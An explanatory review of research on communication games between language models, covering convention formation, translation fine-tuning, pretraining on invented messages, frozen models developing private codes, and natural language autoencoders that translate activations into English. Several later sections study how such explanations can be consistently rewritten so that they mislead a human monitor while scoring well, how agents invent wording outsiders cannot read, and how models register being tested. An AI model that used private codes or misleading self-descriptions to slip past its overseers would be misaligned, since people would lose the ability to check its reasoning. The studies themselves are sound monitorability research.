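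In that case, an apparent pact between two copies may be a habit they both brought to the game. To control for this, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, took rounds from two different pairs that had described the same figure at a similar stage of their games, and combined them as if they were one conversation. Both contributors had described the figure before, but not to each other. If a shared word comes from a pact, it should rarely appear in such a pseudo-pair.

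In real human conversations, about one in five turns contained a term that both partners used, while the 21 human pseudo-pairs shared only 14 expressions in total. Among 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, nearly every turn contained a shared term, both in real pairs (0.979) and in pseudo-pairs (0.982). The agents identified the right figure in 95% of rounds, mostly by using long geometric descriptions that any copy of the model might have written.

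This is good evidence against pacts, but the measure was close to its maximum, so a small effect of shared history could have gone unnoticed. The agents wrote about 59 words or word fragments per turn, against about 7 for people, which made some shared term almost certain to occur. Wang and colleagues also ended a game as soon as an agent gave away a figure's label, so agents mentioned each figure 1.72 times on average, against 3.93 for people. The game didn't reward brevity either. Training that also penalizes long messages, as in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), can produce shorter shared references.

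Models can learn the naming conventions a group of people has developed by reading the group's messages. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave four openly available models messages that people had written in a tangram game, and asked which of 12 figures each message meant. Without earlier messages, the models did only slightly better than guessing. With earlier messages and correct answers from the same group, they reached about 80% accuracy. With the history of other groups, they reached only 30% to 50%, so the models were using what this group had agreed on. But the messages that were hard for models were often not the ones that were hard for people.

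These results come from particular models, and the three from 2026 come from the same model family. Newer models may do better with human partners, but a high score between two copies of a model would not be evidence that they do.

### What human listeners add, and what they miss

Automatic measures check a message against other text or a picture. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models play a game in which partners find out which photographs they share. A standard score for how well a description matches its photograph did not predict success in the game. People had the best results but the lowest matching scores, because they dropped details once their partner knew which photograph they meant.

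A program can sometimes detect that messages convey more than their literal content. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players learn about their own cards mainly from hints, which name only a colour or a number. A program can therefore calculate the exact probability that a played card will fail, given the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The convention gap is this probability minus the actual failure rate. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if a partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

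The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people, 16.4 for people playing with AI partners, and −0.6 for pairs of simple rule-based programs, which mostly played cards they knew to be safe. For agents trained to read more and more into a partner's moves, it rose from 1.6 to 21.7. A similar test would flag "Mike has a hat", since a literal reader would win half of such games and the agents' partner wins more. But the test requires an exact account of each message's literal meaning, which is easy to give for a hint about a colour and hard for an English sentence about a picture. A large gap also does not show whose conventions produced it, since trained agents can come close to the human figure.

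A human listener provides the missing standard, because a person knows the words' ordinary meanings and has no shared history with the speaker. The listener's choice matters, not their impression of the speaker. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, 59% of people who played with the model prompted to seem human believed it was human, even though those pairs were less accurate than pairs of people.

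Picking the right picture is still a narrow test, and even a false message can pass it. If Jenny wears a hat in the target and nobody wears one in the other scene, "Mike is wearing a hat" will probably lead a person to the right picture. A long description can also pass by listing so many details that one of them is bound to help.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested agents only as speakers, and mixed the messages of similar speakers so that people could not get used to any one of them. This made the comparison fair, but left open whether people and an agent would learn each other's habits over time. They did not test how well agents understand people, which was the condition with the lowest accuracy in the first round of Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

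## Can communication between agents improve a pretrained language model?

Wright and Suhr's training made Molmo, a model already trained on English, better at directing people to objects in photographs. Several years earlier, Steinert-Threlkeld, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had proposed the same order of training, with a great deal of text first and a communication game afterwards, in *Emergent Communication Fine-Tuning (EC-FT) for Pretrained Language Models*. They were responding to the argument that a model cannot learn what language means from text alone, and suggested that a game could supply the goals and partners that text lacks.

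Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) ran the main test of the idea in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*. Their definition of EC-FT requires only that one model writes in ordinary language and a second model has to use that text to accomplish something. The name is a little misleading, because no new language needs to emerge. The game is supposed to improve the model's use of an existing language.

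### Teaching a translation model with pictures

Translation systems normally learn from sentences that people have translated. Nepali and Sinhala have few of these, so researchers look for ways to train on separate texts in each language, usually with back-translation. The model translates a Nepali sentence into English, however badly, and then learns to recover the original Nepali from its own English. It does the same in the other direction, and the translations improve as the process repeats.

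Downey and colleagues started with mBART, a 2020 model that learned 25 languages by repairing damaged sentences. Its encoder turns a sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder writes a sentence from such lists. In the game, the decoder is the speaker and the encoder is the listener. Training has three stages.

1. **English captions.** For 2,048 steps, the speaker learns to write human captions for photographs, and the listener learns to use a human caption to pick the right photograph out of eight.
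2. **The game.** For another 2,048 steps, the speaker writes a message about a photograph and the listener has to find that photograph among 16. For each photograph, a random draw decides whether the speaker must write in English or in the other language.
3. **Back-translation.** This takes 8,192 steps, as many as in the comparison system that never plays.

The captions are only in English, so the model never sees a photograph together with a human sentence in Nepali.

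The researchers tried two versions of the game, and in both the listener chooses among photographs. With image input, an extra network layer turns the photograph into 32 lists of numbers, which the speaker reads in place of the usual encoded sentence. With text input, the speaker reads an encoded English caption of the photograph, so when it writes in Nepali it is in effect translating the caption.

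The listener condenses the message into a single list of numbers and measures its squared distance $d_j$ from the list for each photograph $j$. The loss for a target $t$ is

$$\ell_{\text{choice}} = -\log\frac{\exp(1/d_t)}{\sum_j \exp(1/d_j)}$$

Suppose three photographs are at squared distances of 0.5 (the target), 1 and 2. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the listener gives the target a probability of 0.63, and the loss is 0.46. If training reduces the target's distance to 0.25, the probability rises to 0.93 and the loss falls to 0.08. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax carries the error signal back to the speaker.

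A second term is meant to prevent language drift:

$$L = \ell_{\text{choice}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(S_k\,\|\,Q_k)$$

Here $K$ is the length of the message, $S_k$ is the speaker's probability distribution over the $k$-th word, and $Q_k$ is a frozen language model's distribution given the same preceding words. The term is large when the speaker favours words that are improbable under the language model. The language model never receives the photograph, so the term preserves the form of the language but does little for its accuracy, like the language-model reward in Lee and colleagues' translation game.

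### Why pictures might bring two languages together

Back-translation needs an encoder that already turns an English sentence and its Nepali translation into similar numbers. Otherwise, a decoder that can write English from encoded English will do poorly on encoded Nepali. The game might bring the two encodings closer. If the target is a photograph of a dog on a beach, a successful message in either language has to lead the listener to the numbers for that photograph. Training on the game therefore encourages the encoder to represent the English and Nepali messages similarly, even though they are never labelled as translations of each other.

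This argument has the same gap as Lowe, Gupta and colleagues' ten-word game. If the speaker used the Nepali word for "boat" whenever it saw a dog, and the listener learned to expect this, both languages would still lead to the right photograph, but the translations would be wrong. The Nepali that mBART learned before the game, the language-model term, and the real Nepali text in the last stage all work against such a swap. Downey and colleagues scored only the final translations, so their results don't show how well the Nepali messages kept their meanings during the game.

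### The results of 36 runs

Downey and colleagues trained systems to translate between English and four other languages, with three random seeds for each setting. The table gives the BLEU score of every run, averaged over both directions of translation.

| Language | Back-translation only | Game with image input | Game with text input |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.24, 22.39, 22.33 | 21.81, 21.93, 21.67 | 21.81, 22.42, 22.19 |
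| Chinese | 14.28, 14.89, 14.90 | 14.13, 14.14, 15.30 | 15.58, 0.10, 15.43 |
| Nepali | 3.34, 3.39, 3.60 | 3.19, 3.26, 3.43 | 0.04, 0.07, 4.14 |
| Sinhala | 2.91, 2.95, 2.78 | 0.04, 0.01, 0.03 | 2.72, 0.10, 3.02 |

Their main results compare the best run in each cell. By that measure, the game with text input beat back-translation in all four languages. Nepali improved most, from 3.60 to 4.14 (15%), while German barely improved, from 22.39 to 22.42. The game with image input helped only Chinese, and Sinhala fell from 2.95 to 0.04.

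The other runs make the text-input result much less convincing. Four of the 12 text-input runs failed almost completely, including two of the three for Nepali, while none of the 12 runs with back-translation alone did. Averaging all three runs instead of taking the best makes text input worse than back-translation in every language. For Nepali, text input averages 1.42 and back-translation 3.44.

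Taking the best run can be reasonable, because a small set of human translations is enough to expose a failed run, and a user could then discard it and train again in about a day on one graphics processor. But comparing the best of three runs favours whichever method varies more. The gain for Chinese has the best support, since both runs that did not fail scored higher than all three runs without the game. The gain for Nepali depends on a single run. For German and Sinhala, some of the runs that did not fail scored higher than those without the game and others scored lower.

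The absolute gain for Nepali is also small, at about half a BLEU point, while German scores 22. The best Nepali system scored −0.24 on COMET, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation, against −0.29 without the game. A score of 0 means average quality, and another run without the game reached −0.27.

### Did the pictures cause the gains?

The experiments can't separate the effect of the game from the effects of other changes. The systems that played also trained on English captions, and no system trained on the captions without playing. During back-translation, the systems that played also had half the comparison system's learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and a looser early limit on the model's vocabulary. Either difference could move a BLEU score by half a point.

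If the link to pictures were responsible, better information about the pictures should help. Downey and colleagues replaced their image network with one from CLIP, a stronger model trained to match images with captions. With text input, the best German run fell from 22.42 to 22.23 and the best Sinhala run from 3.02 to 2.61. The best Nepali run reached 1.62, less than half the score of back-translation alone.

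With image input, though, the same change raised the best Sinhala run from 0.04 to 2.82, close to its score without any game. Image quality may matter more in that version because the speaker has to write from the photograph. Downey and colleagues offer a related explanation for why image input did badly. Image input trains the decoder to read numbers from photographs, while translation requires it to read numbers from the encoder.

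They also tried alternating between the game and back-translation, following Lowe, Gupta and colleagues' advice to keep returning to supervised learning. Translation scores fell slightly for German and rose slightly for Sinhala. They acknowledge that they don't know how the game helps and that the results vary a great deal between seeds. They chose many of the settings by trial, so better ones may exist. The study shows that a large pretrained model can still translate after training in such a game, at least in most runs. It gives little reason to think that a tie to the visible world improved the translations.

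### Pretraining on invented messages

Other researchers train a model first on a code that agents invented in a game, and then on a small amount of human text. In *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation* (2020), Li, Ponti and colleagues had agents play a referential game with images, and used the trained networks as the starting point for a translation system. The gains were largest when the system had very few human translations to learn from. The researchers needed extra measures, including a penalty for moving too far from the starting weights, to transfer what the agents had learned to translation.

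In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a speaker and a listener on more than 2.8 million photographs, had the speaker write a message of up to 15 symbols about each, and trained a new language model on these messages. They call this corpus transfer. They then trained the model on two million tokens (words or word fragments) of Wikipedia in one of ten languages, including Hebrew, Basque and Japanese.

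They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point, so lower is better. Training first on two million tokens of invented messages lowered perplexity by 24.6% on average, compared with no earlier training. This worked better than training first on two million tokens of Spanish Wikipedia, possibly because the messages are short and repetitive, which makes them easier to learn from. The advantage disappeared when the earlier training increased to 30 million tokens, which lowered perplexity by a further 2.4% with invented messages and 23.8% with Spanish.

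To find out what the model gained from the messages, Yao and colleagues changed them in several ways, using 15 million tokens each time.

| What the model learned from first | Perplexity in Romanian | Perplexity in Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 265 | 446 |
| Messages about photographs | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages, with the symbols in each one shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages from a speaker that never trained | 313 | 575 |
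| Messages from agents that played with random numbers instead of photographs | 245 | 489 |

Messages from an untrained speaker did harm, so training in the game mattered. The order of the symbols mattered little, because shuffled messages kept more than 80% of the gain in Romanian and almost 90% in Hebrew.

The last row averages three very different runs, so it doesn't show that photographs were essential. In two runs the agents never learned to play, and their messages did harm. In the third they won more than 90% of games, and their messages lowered the perplexity in Hebrew to 388. Yao and colleagues point out that this is still worse than the 375 for photographs, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 14. Messages about nothing visible may help almost as much, provided that the agents learn to win. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents also won games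 on noise. Photographs made the agents win more reliably, which is a different benefit from giving their messages meaning.

A regular language of nested brackets, which refers to nothing, also lowered perplexity, though usually somewhat less than the agents' invented messages did. Almost any text with suitable patterns evidently helps a model learn to predict the next word.

Captioning is a better test of meaning, because the model has to connect words with images. Yao and colleagues trained a captioning model to produce the agents' messages from photographs before it learned from English captions. With 5,000 captioned images, this raised its BLEU score from 14.1 to 15.3, compared with 18.5 for a model that had first learned from millions of English captions. With about 500,000 image–caption pairs, neither kind of earlier training made much difference. Shuffled or meaningless text could not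 have helped, so the messages must have carried some information about what the photographs contained, though it might have been only texture or colour.

### Scoring a code by what it teaches

*XferBench* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) turns corpus transfer into a benchmark for invented languages. A small language model of about 60 million weights trains on 15 million tokens of the invented language. The benchmark then replaces the layers tied to particular symbols with randomly initialized ones and trains the model on two million tokens of each of Yao and colleagues' ten languages. The score is the average error in predicting new text in those languages. Boldt and Mortensen treat a lower error as evidence that neural networks process the invented language more as they process human language.

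The benchmark needs only a file of messages, so it is easy to apply to almost any experiment, but it can't detect what the messages are about. If a researcher swapped "red" with "boat" throughout a file of English, the score would be the same apart from chance, because the patterns would be the same and the benchmark discards the symbol-specific layers. A good score is therefore evidence of a human-like form, which is one part of a tie to human language, but it isn't evidence of a tie to the world. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses the score as the target when choosing settings for the agents' game, so it directly selects for human-likeness only in that sense.

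Yao and colleagues had proposed a measure that does involve meaning. They trained a translator to turn the agents' messages into human captions of the same photographs and scored the result. Across 200 versions of the agents' code, this score had a correlation of 0.83 with the benefit for Hebrew. The correlation was 0.74 for success in the game and 0.003 for topographic similarity, which researchers often use as a sign of a structured code.

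The approach has also been used beyond text. In *EC^2* (2023), agents' messages describe videos of a task, and a language model learns to connect them with the movements in the videos before it learns to control a robot from a few demonstrations. *Emergent Corpus Pre-Training Benefits Vision Language Models* reports that training on messages from a referential game more than doubled a model's accuracy at finding the object a phrase refers to. This is a relative gain, and the method is meant for models with little other training data.

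In *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024), Boldt and Mortensen call the translation, corpus-transfer and robot studies proofs of concept. They object that the experiments cover few tasks and lack rigorous comparisons with established alternatives, such as training first on a related human language. Yao and colleagues' comparison with Spanish suggests that human text would work better than agents' messages where there is enough of it.

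### Rewarding success and brevity

Downey and colleagues used a game to improve translation, and the corpus-transfer studies used one to produce text. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues used a game to improve communication itself in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They wanted models to shorten their descriptions over a conversation, as Brennan's speakers did, and they tested the result with people.

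The speaker and listener see the same four images and play 20 turns, so each image is the target five times. Both can read all earlier turns. On each turn, the speaker writes four candidate descriptions, and the listener guesses the target from each one separately. The researchers record which guesses are right, then pair better descriptions with worse ones and train the speaker to make the better one in each pair more probable.

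| Candidate description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "a man flying a red kite on the beach" | 9 | Right |
| "man with a red kite" | 5 | Right |
| "the red kite" | 3 | Wrong |
| "kite" | 1 | Wrong |

The better description in each pair is the shortest one that worked, here "man with a red kite", which is paired with each of the other three. If the researchers rewarded only success, the two longest descriptions would count as equally good, so nothing would discourage longer ones. If they rewarded only brevity, "kite" would beat the other three.

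The pairs never compare one turn with an earlier one, so no rule requires descriptions to shrink during a game. They can still shrink because the listener knows more in later turns. "The red kite" may fail on the first turn but succeed on the tenth, once the listener has learned which image the speaker calls that. The shortest description that works is therefore longer at the beginning of a game than at the end.

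Vaduguru and colleagues trained research versions of Gemma-3-12B, an openly available model from Google, and tested them in about 250 games with human listeners, using photographs and tangrams. Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by about 15%. Over a game with tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to these models than to a speaker trained on success alone.

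The speaker trained on success alone led people to the right image more often, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over a game. The researchers tested the speakers trained on brevity alone with machine listeners, not people. For photographs they used GPT-5-mini, which did little better than chance. For tangrams they used the listener from training, whose accuracy fell. When they repeated the main training with Mistral's Pixtral model, messages to GPT-5-mini about photographs shrank by only 13%, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

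Unlike the captioners that Lazaridou and colleagues trained by reward, this speaker became more useful to people after training on a game changed its weights. Several features of the design probably helped. The listener stayed fixed, so the two models couldn't develop a private code together. The speaker learned from a single batch of 400 or 500 games, which left it little time to exploit the listener's quirks, and a penalty kept it near its original state. The researchers did not vary these features, so we don't know how much each one helped.

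They describe the training as needing no additional human-produced data. That is true of conversations, since the models saw no examples of people shortening their descriptions. But the listener had first learned from human captions of photographs, and the tangram models from descriptions people had written in other games. This is close to the approach of Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, who arrived at training on human language first and through play afterwards.

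It is also unclear how far the speakers formed conventions with a particular partner. Later messages reused words from earlier ones and dropped details, as human conventions do. However, Vaduguru and colleagues did not run the check that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-5, which combines turns from different pairs to see whether the same words appear anyway. A speaker that shortened "the bird with a triangle tail" to "the bird" for every listener would look the same in these results as one that adapted to its partner. People don't always settle on a convention either. Nine of the 30 human speakers who described photographs, and six of the 12 who described tangrams, kept changing their wording to the end.

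No developer has publicly reported training a widely used language model with EC-FT, invented messages, or repeated reference games like these, though some may have tried, since developers disclose little about their training. The published experiments used mBART, small networks and modified research copies of openly available models. The experiment with the best evidence from people trained its models to play a game with four images.

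## What do pretrained models say to each other when only success counts?

Agents that already know English don't have to agree on what an arbitrary symbol means, because both partners learned the meanings of their words from similar text. But a game rewards a correct choice equally whether the speaker used a word in its ordinary sense or a private one, and a length limit gives the speaker a reason to abandon ordinary words altogether. Reinforcement learning had already turned "punk" into a word for a child in the translation game. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 kept the models' weights fixed and changed only their instructions and the examples they were shown.

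### Made-up words for short messages

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used a referential game in which the speaker and listener saw the same ten images, which were flags, photographs or computer-made scenes of simple shapes. With up to 100 words of ordinary English per description, pairs of GPT-4o models picked the right flag 97% of the time, the right photograph 100% and the right scene 95%. With one word, the figures were 78%, 91% and 50%. Each result is an average over 300 rounds.

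The one-word limit also led GPT-4o to invent words without being asked. New words made up 46% of its descriptions of flags, 14% of those of photographs and 64% of those of scenes. With two words it invented almost none, and a Qwen model from Alibaba invented none at any of these lengths. These percentages include both compounds that a stranger could work out, such as "Surfdog", and words that mean nothing without an explanation, such as "Zylo".

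The researchers then told GPT-4o to invent a concise language for the images before play began. With descriptions of about ten characters, the invented language reached 89% accuracy on flags, compared with 79% for ordinary English. They report that it consistently did better on flags and photographs but not on the scenes. A listener that took the messages for ordinary English scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on scenes. Carmeli and colleagues also found that models can develop wording that outside observers struggle to interpret.

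Calling some of this communication "language" is generous, because a vocabulary that covers ten images can be a list of ten names that stop being useful when the images change.

### A code in two sets of instructions

In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) had two models from different developers communicate without words. GLM-5 was the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the listener. Each object was a string of four letters from a set of eight, which gave 4,096 objects. Each message was a string of 12 symbols from a set of two, neither of which appeared in the objects. The listener had to choose among eight objects, and afterwards both agents learned only whether the choice was right.

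Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each of the two agents' instructions using only that agent's record of past rounds. In some runs, the agents could also see their own last 19 rounds. The table shows accuracy on objects that had not appeared during play.

| Instructions | Agents cannot see recent rounds | Agents can see recent rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 25% |
| Rewritten | 45% | 89% |

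Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy, but a listener without any code could reach 59% by matching repetitions, since an object with a repeated letter tends to produce a message with a repeated block. Only the agents given both the recent rounds and rewritten instructions beat 59%. These agents were still 91% accurate after the recent rounds were hidden, so the rewritten instructions must have contained the code.

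Both sets of instructions contained the same encoding. Each of the eight letters gets a number, starting from 0, in the order the game specifies, and each number is written in three-digit binary. If the order is b, z, n, v, k, j, q, x, then "zjvx" becomes 1, 5, 3, 7. With "g" for 0 and "m" for 1, the message is ggm mgm gmm mmm.

There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair eight letters with eight three-symbol blocks, and untrained networks could have settled on any of them. A programmer would try counting upwards in binary first. Claude wrote both sets of instructions, so the agreement may come as much from its habits as from the two players. The experiment is good evidence that two different models can use a common code, but weaker evidence that they can find one.

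A harder game supports this interpretation. It had 216 objects of three letters each, and messages of eight binary symbols. Each letter can take six values, so encoding the letters separately would require three symbols per letter, or nine in all. The agents therefore need a rule for the whole object, such as reading the letters as digits in base 6. If "kbq" stands for 3, 5, 4, its value is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110 in binary.

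The pair reached at most 11% in this game, where guessing gives 5%. When Anand and colleagues gave the listener the speaker's rule, it chose correctly 97% of the time. It could apply the rule but not discover it, partly because its 19 remembered rounds included only about one success on average. The researchers then penalised the speaker for using one message for two objects, kept successful rounds in the listener's memory for longer, and optimised the speaker first. One of ten runs reached 88%, while the other nine averaged 14%. When GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than Claude, rewrote the instructions, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87%.

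With this method, a person can read the code in the instructions, which is impossible when the code is spread over a network's weights.

### A vocabulary shared with people

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 models and 15 mixed pairs. The 27 objects varied in shape, colour and number, with three values for each. The partners first learned random labels such as "watopo" for 15 of the objects. They then took turns, with one describing an object and the other picking it out of four. The people practised the labels, while the models had the whole vocabulary in their prompts.

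Pairs of people improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round and did not improve after that. Mixed pairs reached 66%, the lowest final score but well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The models' vocabularies were less precise than people's. On average, 62% of the models' labels were distinct, compared with 84% for people, and the models' labels were longer. Giving two objects the same label does little harm in this game. If one of them is the target and the three wrong candidates are drawn at random from the 14 other objects, the other appears in 3/14, or 21%, of games. The listener then has to guess between the two, so the speaker and listener lose about one game in ten. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the wrong candidates did not require specific labels.

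The mixed pairs' labels were more like people's in length and variety. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the models were the more flexible partners. They call all three kinds of vocabulary "referentially grounded", meaning that partners can use them successfully to pick out objects. Grounding in this sense ties the labels to a partner's understanding and to the three properties the researchers chose.

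### Describing a model's internal state in English

In the games so far, the speaker describes an object that an experimenter can also see. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to describe a language model's activations, which nobody can read directly. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model's network produces as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to express one activation in English.

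1. The researchers take an activation from one layer of the model they want to study.
2. The verbalizer, a further-trained copy of that model, receives the activation and writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, another copy cut off after that layer, receives only the text and tries to recover the original numbers.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the recovered numbers are close to the original, and the reconstructor learns directly from its error.

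This is the autoencoder method that Lin and colleagues used for their agents, with English text instead of ten bits. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) treats it as a communication game in which the verbalizer is the speaker, the reconstructor is the listener and the activation is the target. A person who reads the text to learn what the model is doing is a listener who took no part in the training.

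The reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The verbalizer writes readable English because both copies first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and because a penalty during the game discourages the verbalizer from departing from that style.

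The explanations still contain real information. At one point in a rhyming poem, they indicated that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words about rabbits in the explanation with words about mice, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with a rhyme about a mouse about half the time. But explanations also include false details. For example, an explanation of a text about a dynasty might name a king who never appears in it.

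### Good reconstruction from a false description

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out misleading explanations. Take a working pair with verbalizer $V$ and reconstructor $R$. Let $\sigma$ be any consistent rewriting of texts, such as swapping "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Apply it to everything the verbalizer writes, and reverse it before the reconstructor reads the text:

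$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

The rewriting cancels out, so every reconstruction score stays the same. But a person would mistake a conversation about trademarks for one about copyright. Lin and colleagues' agents were just as free to choose what the bits in their messages meant.

The proof shows what the objective permits, which may differ from what training usually produces. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, is closer to practice. They trained one NLA from the usual starting explanations and another from implausible ones. The two recovered nearly the same share of the variation (0.70 and 0.68), but a language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The starting explanations influenced plausibility far more than the reconstruction score did, although even 7.6% is low.

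Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying a state and describing it. A text can single out an activation, as a fingerprint does a person, and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model. They cite the Anthropic team's finding that explanations mention being tested more often during evaluations than in real use. Making the tests more realistic reduced these mentions, which shows that the explanations track some difference between the two situations. But Šekrst and Geld argue that the activation might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested.

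Longer training does not necessarily help. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. In Chen's remedy, the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation, instead of making a single best guess. In tests on three model families, this kept the explanations useful and slowed the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but that extended training could lower some of the scores for auditing a model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead proposes training the model under study so that simple probes can read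 chosen facts from its activations.

### What the wrong candidates demand of a message

In a referential game, the wrong candidates determine how specific a message has to be. If the other candidates are conversations about cooking and football, "a legal question" is enough to identify one about trademarks, but if one of them is the same conversation with "copyright" in place of "trademark", the message has to include the word "trademark". Omoto and Taniguchi's listener did worse when the wrong images resembled the target.

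NLA training has no wrong candidates. The verbalizer is rewarded only for how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation, so a detail is worth including if it noticeably changes the reconstruction, whether or not it matters to a reader. Denamganaï therefore predicted that explanations would be good for identifying which conversation an activation came from, but poor for distinguishing a true statement about that conversation from a similar false one.

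To test this, Denamganaï had a language model write short true statements about 96 conversations and then alter one or two claims in each to produce up to eight false versions. Another model, the judge, read either the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation or the conversation itself, and had to choose the true statement. The score is the share of false statements ranked below the true one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Because a judge can sometimes spot the original wording without any evidence, Denamganaï also measured the score with evidence from an unrelated conversation. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

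| What the judge read | Against statements about other conversations | Against altered statements | Altered statements, with unrelated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NLA's explanation | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |
| The conversation | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |

With altered statements, the score was 0.563 with unrelated evidence and 0.615 with the explanation, so the explanation closed only 12% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Reading the conversation closed nearly all of it. For Gemma-3-12B, the explanation closed 26% of the gap.

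The explanations may not be the only cause of the gap, because the activation itself may not hold these details in an accessible form. A simple probe that read the activation directly closed only 17% of the gap, and 5% after the true statements were reworded. The score for reading the conversation is also somewhat inflated, because Denamganaï had discarded false statements that a model with access to the conversation failed to reject. Private codes between verbalizer and reconstructor were not the main cause either. Gemma's reconstructor read the Qwen explanations about as well as Qwen's own did, though Qwen's reconstructor did worse than Gemma's own on the Gemma explanations.

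In a second experiment, the activation held information that the explanations mostly lacked. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint pointing to an answer. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The conversation looks the same in both cases, so only the model's processing can distinguish them. A probe on the activation told the cases apart with a score between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model and the question set, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 465 Qwen explanations or 630 Gemma explanations mentioned a hint, and they gave a judge very little help in telling the cases apart.

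That is direct evidence that information is lost between the activation and the English text, but it comes from one position in the text and two fairly small models. Bazzani and Mossing's versions, which can use activations from several layers and positions, did better on auditing tests that included spotting when a hint had misled a model. Denamganaï suggests adding a training term that rewards explanations for separating true statements from altered ones, but has not tested it.

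### Keeping only the terms that two agents use alike

When agents can observe the same things, researchers can compare their use of words directly. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) address the risk that one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases" while the two understand "high-risk" differently. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, they treat a term's meaning for an agent as the situations in which the agent would accept or reject it. Their procedure certifies one term at a time.

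1. Both agents judge the same events, such as social media posts, and answer whether the term applies, does not apply, or neither.
2. A public record stores every answer, so that outsiders can check the result.
3. For the $k$ events on which both gave a definite answer, the procedure counts contradictions and calculates an upper limit $u$ on the true rate.
4. The term enters the shared vocabulary if $u$ is below a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite answers often enough.
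5. For decisions that require agreement, the agents then use only certified terms.

The upper limit allows for the chance that a small sample looks better than it should:

$$u=\frac{c+z^2/2+z\sqrt{c(k-c)/k+z^2/4}}{k+z^2}$$

Here $c$ is the number of contradictions among the $k$ comparisons, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With a threshold of 5%, a term needs at least 52 comparisons if none is a contradiction, or 87 if one is.

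Schoenegger and colleagues simulated pairs of agents with six colour terms and a little random error.

| Simulated agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Terms certified (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meanings | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| One agent differs on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The last two rows give the reported cuts in disagreement of 72% and 96%. The 96% cut is less useful than it sounds, because in 95 of 100 runs with random meanings, the agents had no approved vocabulary left. That is the right outcome for agents that share no meanings. But agents with identical meanings also lost more than two terms on average, because the test demands strong evidence from noisy samples.

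Another experiment used two copies of a small Qwen model, trained on differently labelled examples of content moderation. Certification cut disagreement by 51%, from 5.3% to 2.6%. The test covered 50 new events and the two certified terms, "benign" and "sensitive". That allows at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% represents at most two contradictions. The agents lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", the terms a moderation system would need most.

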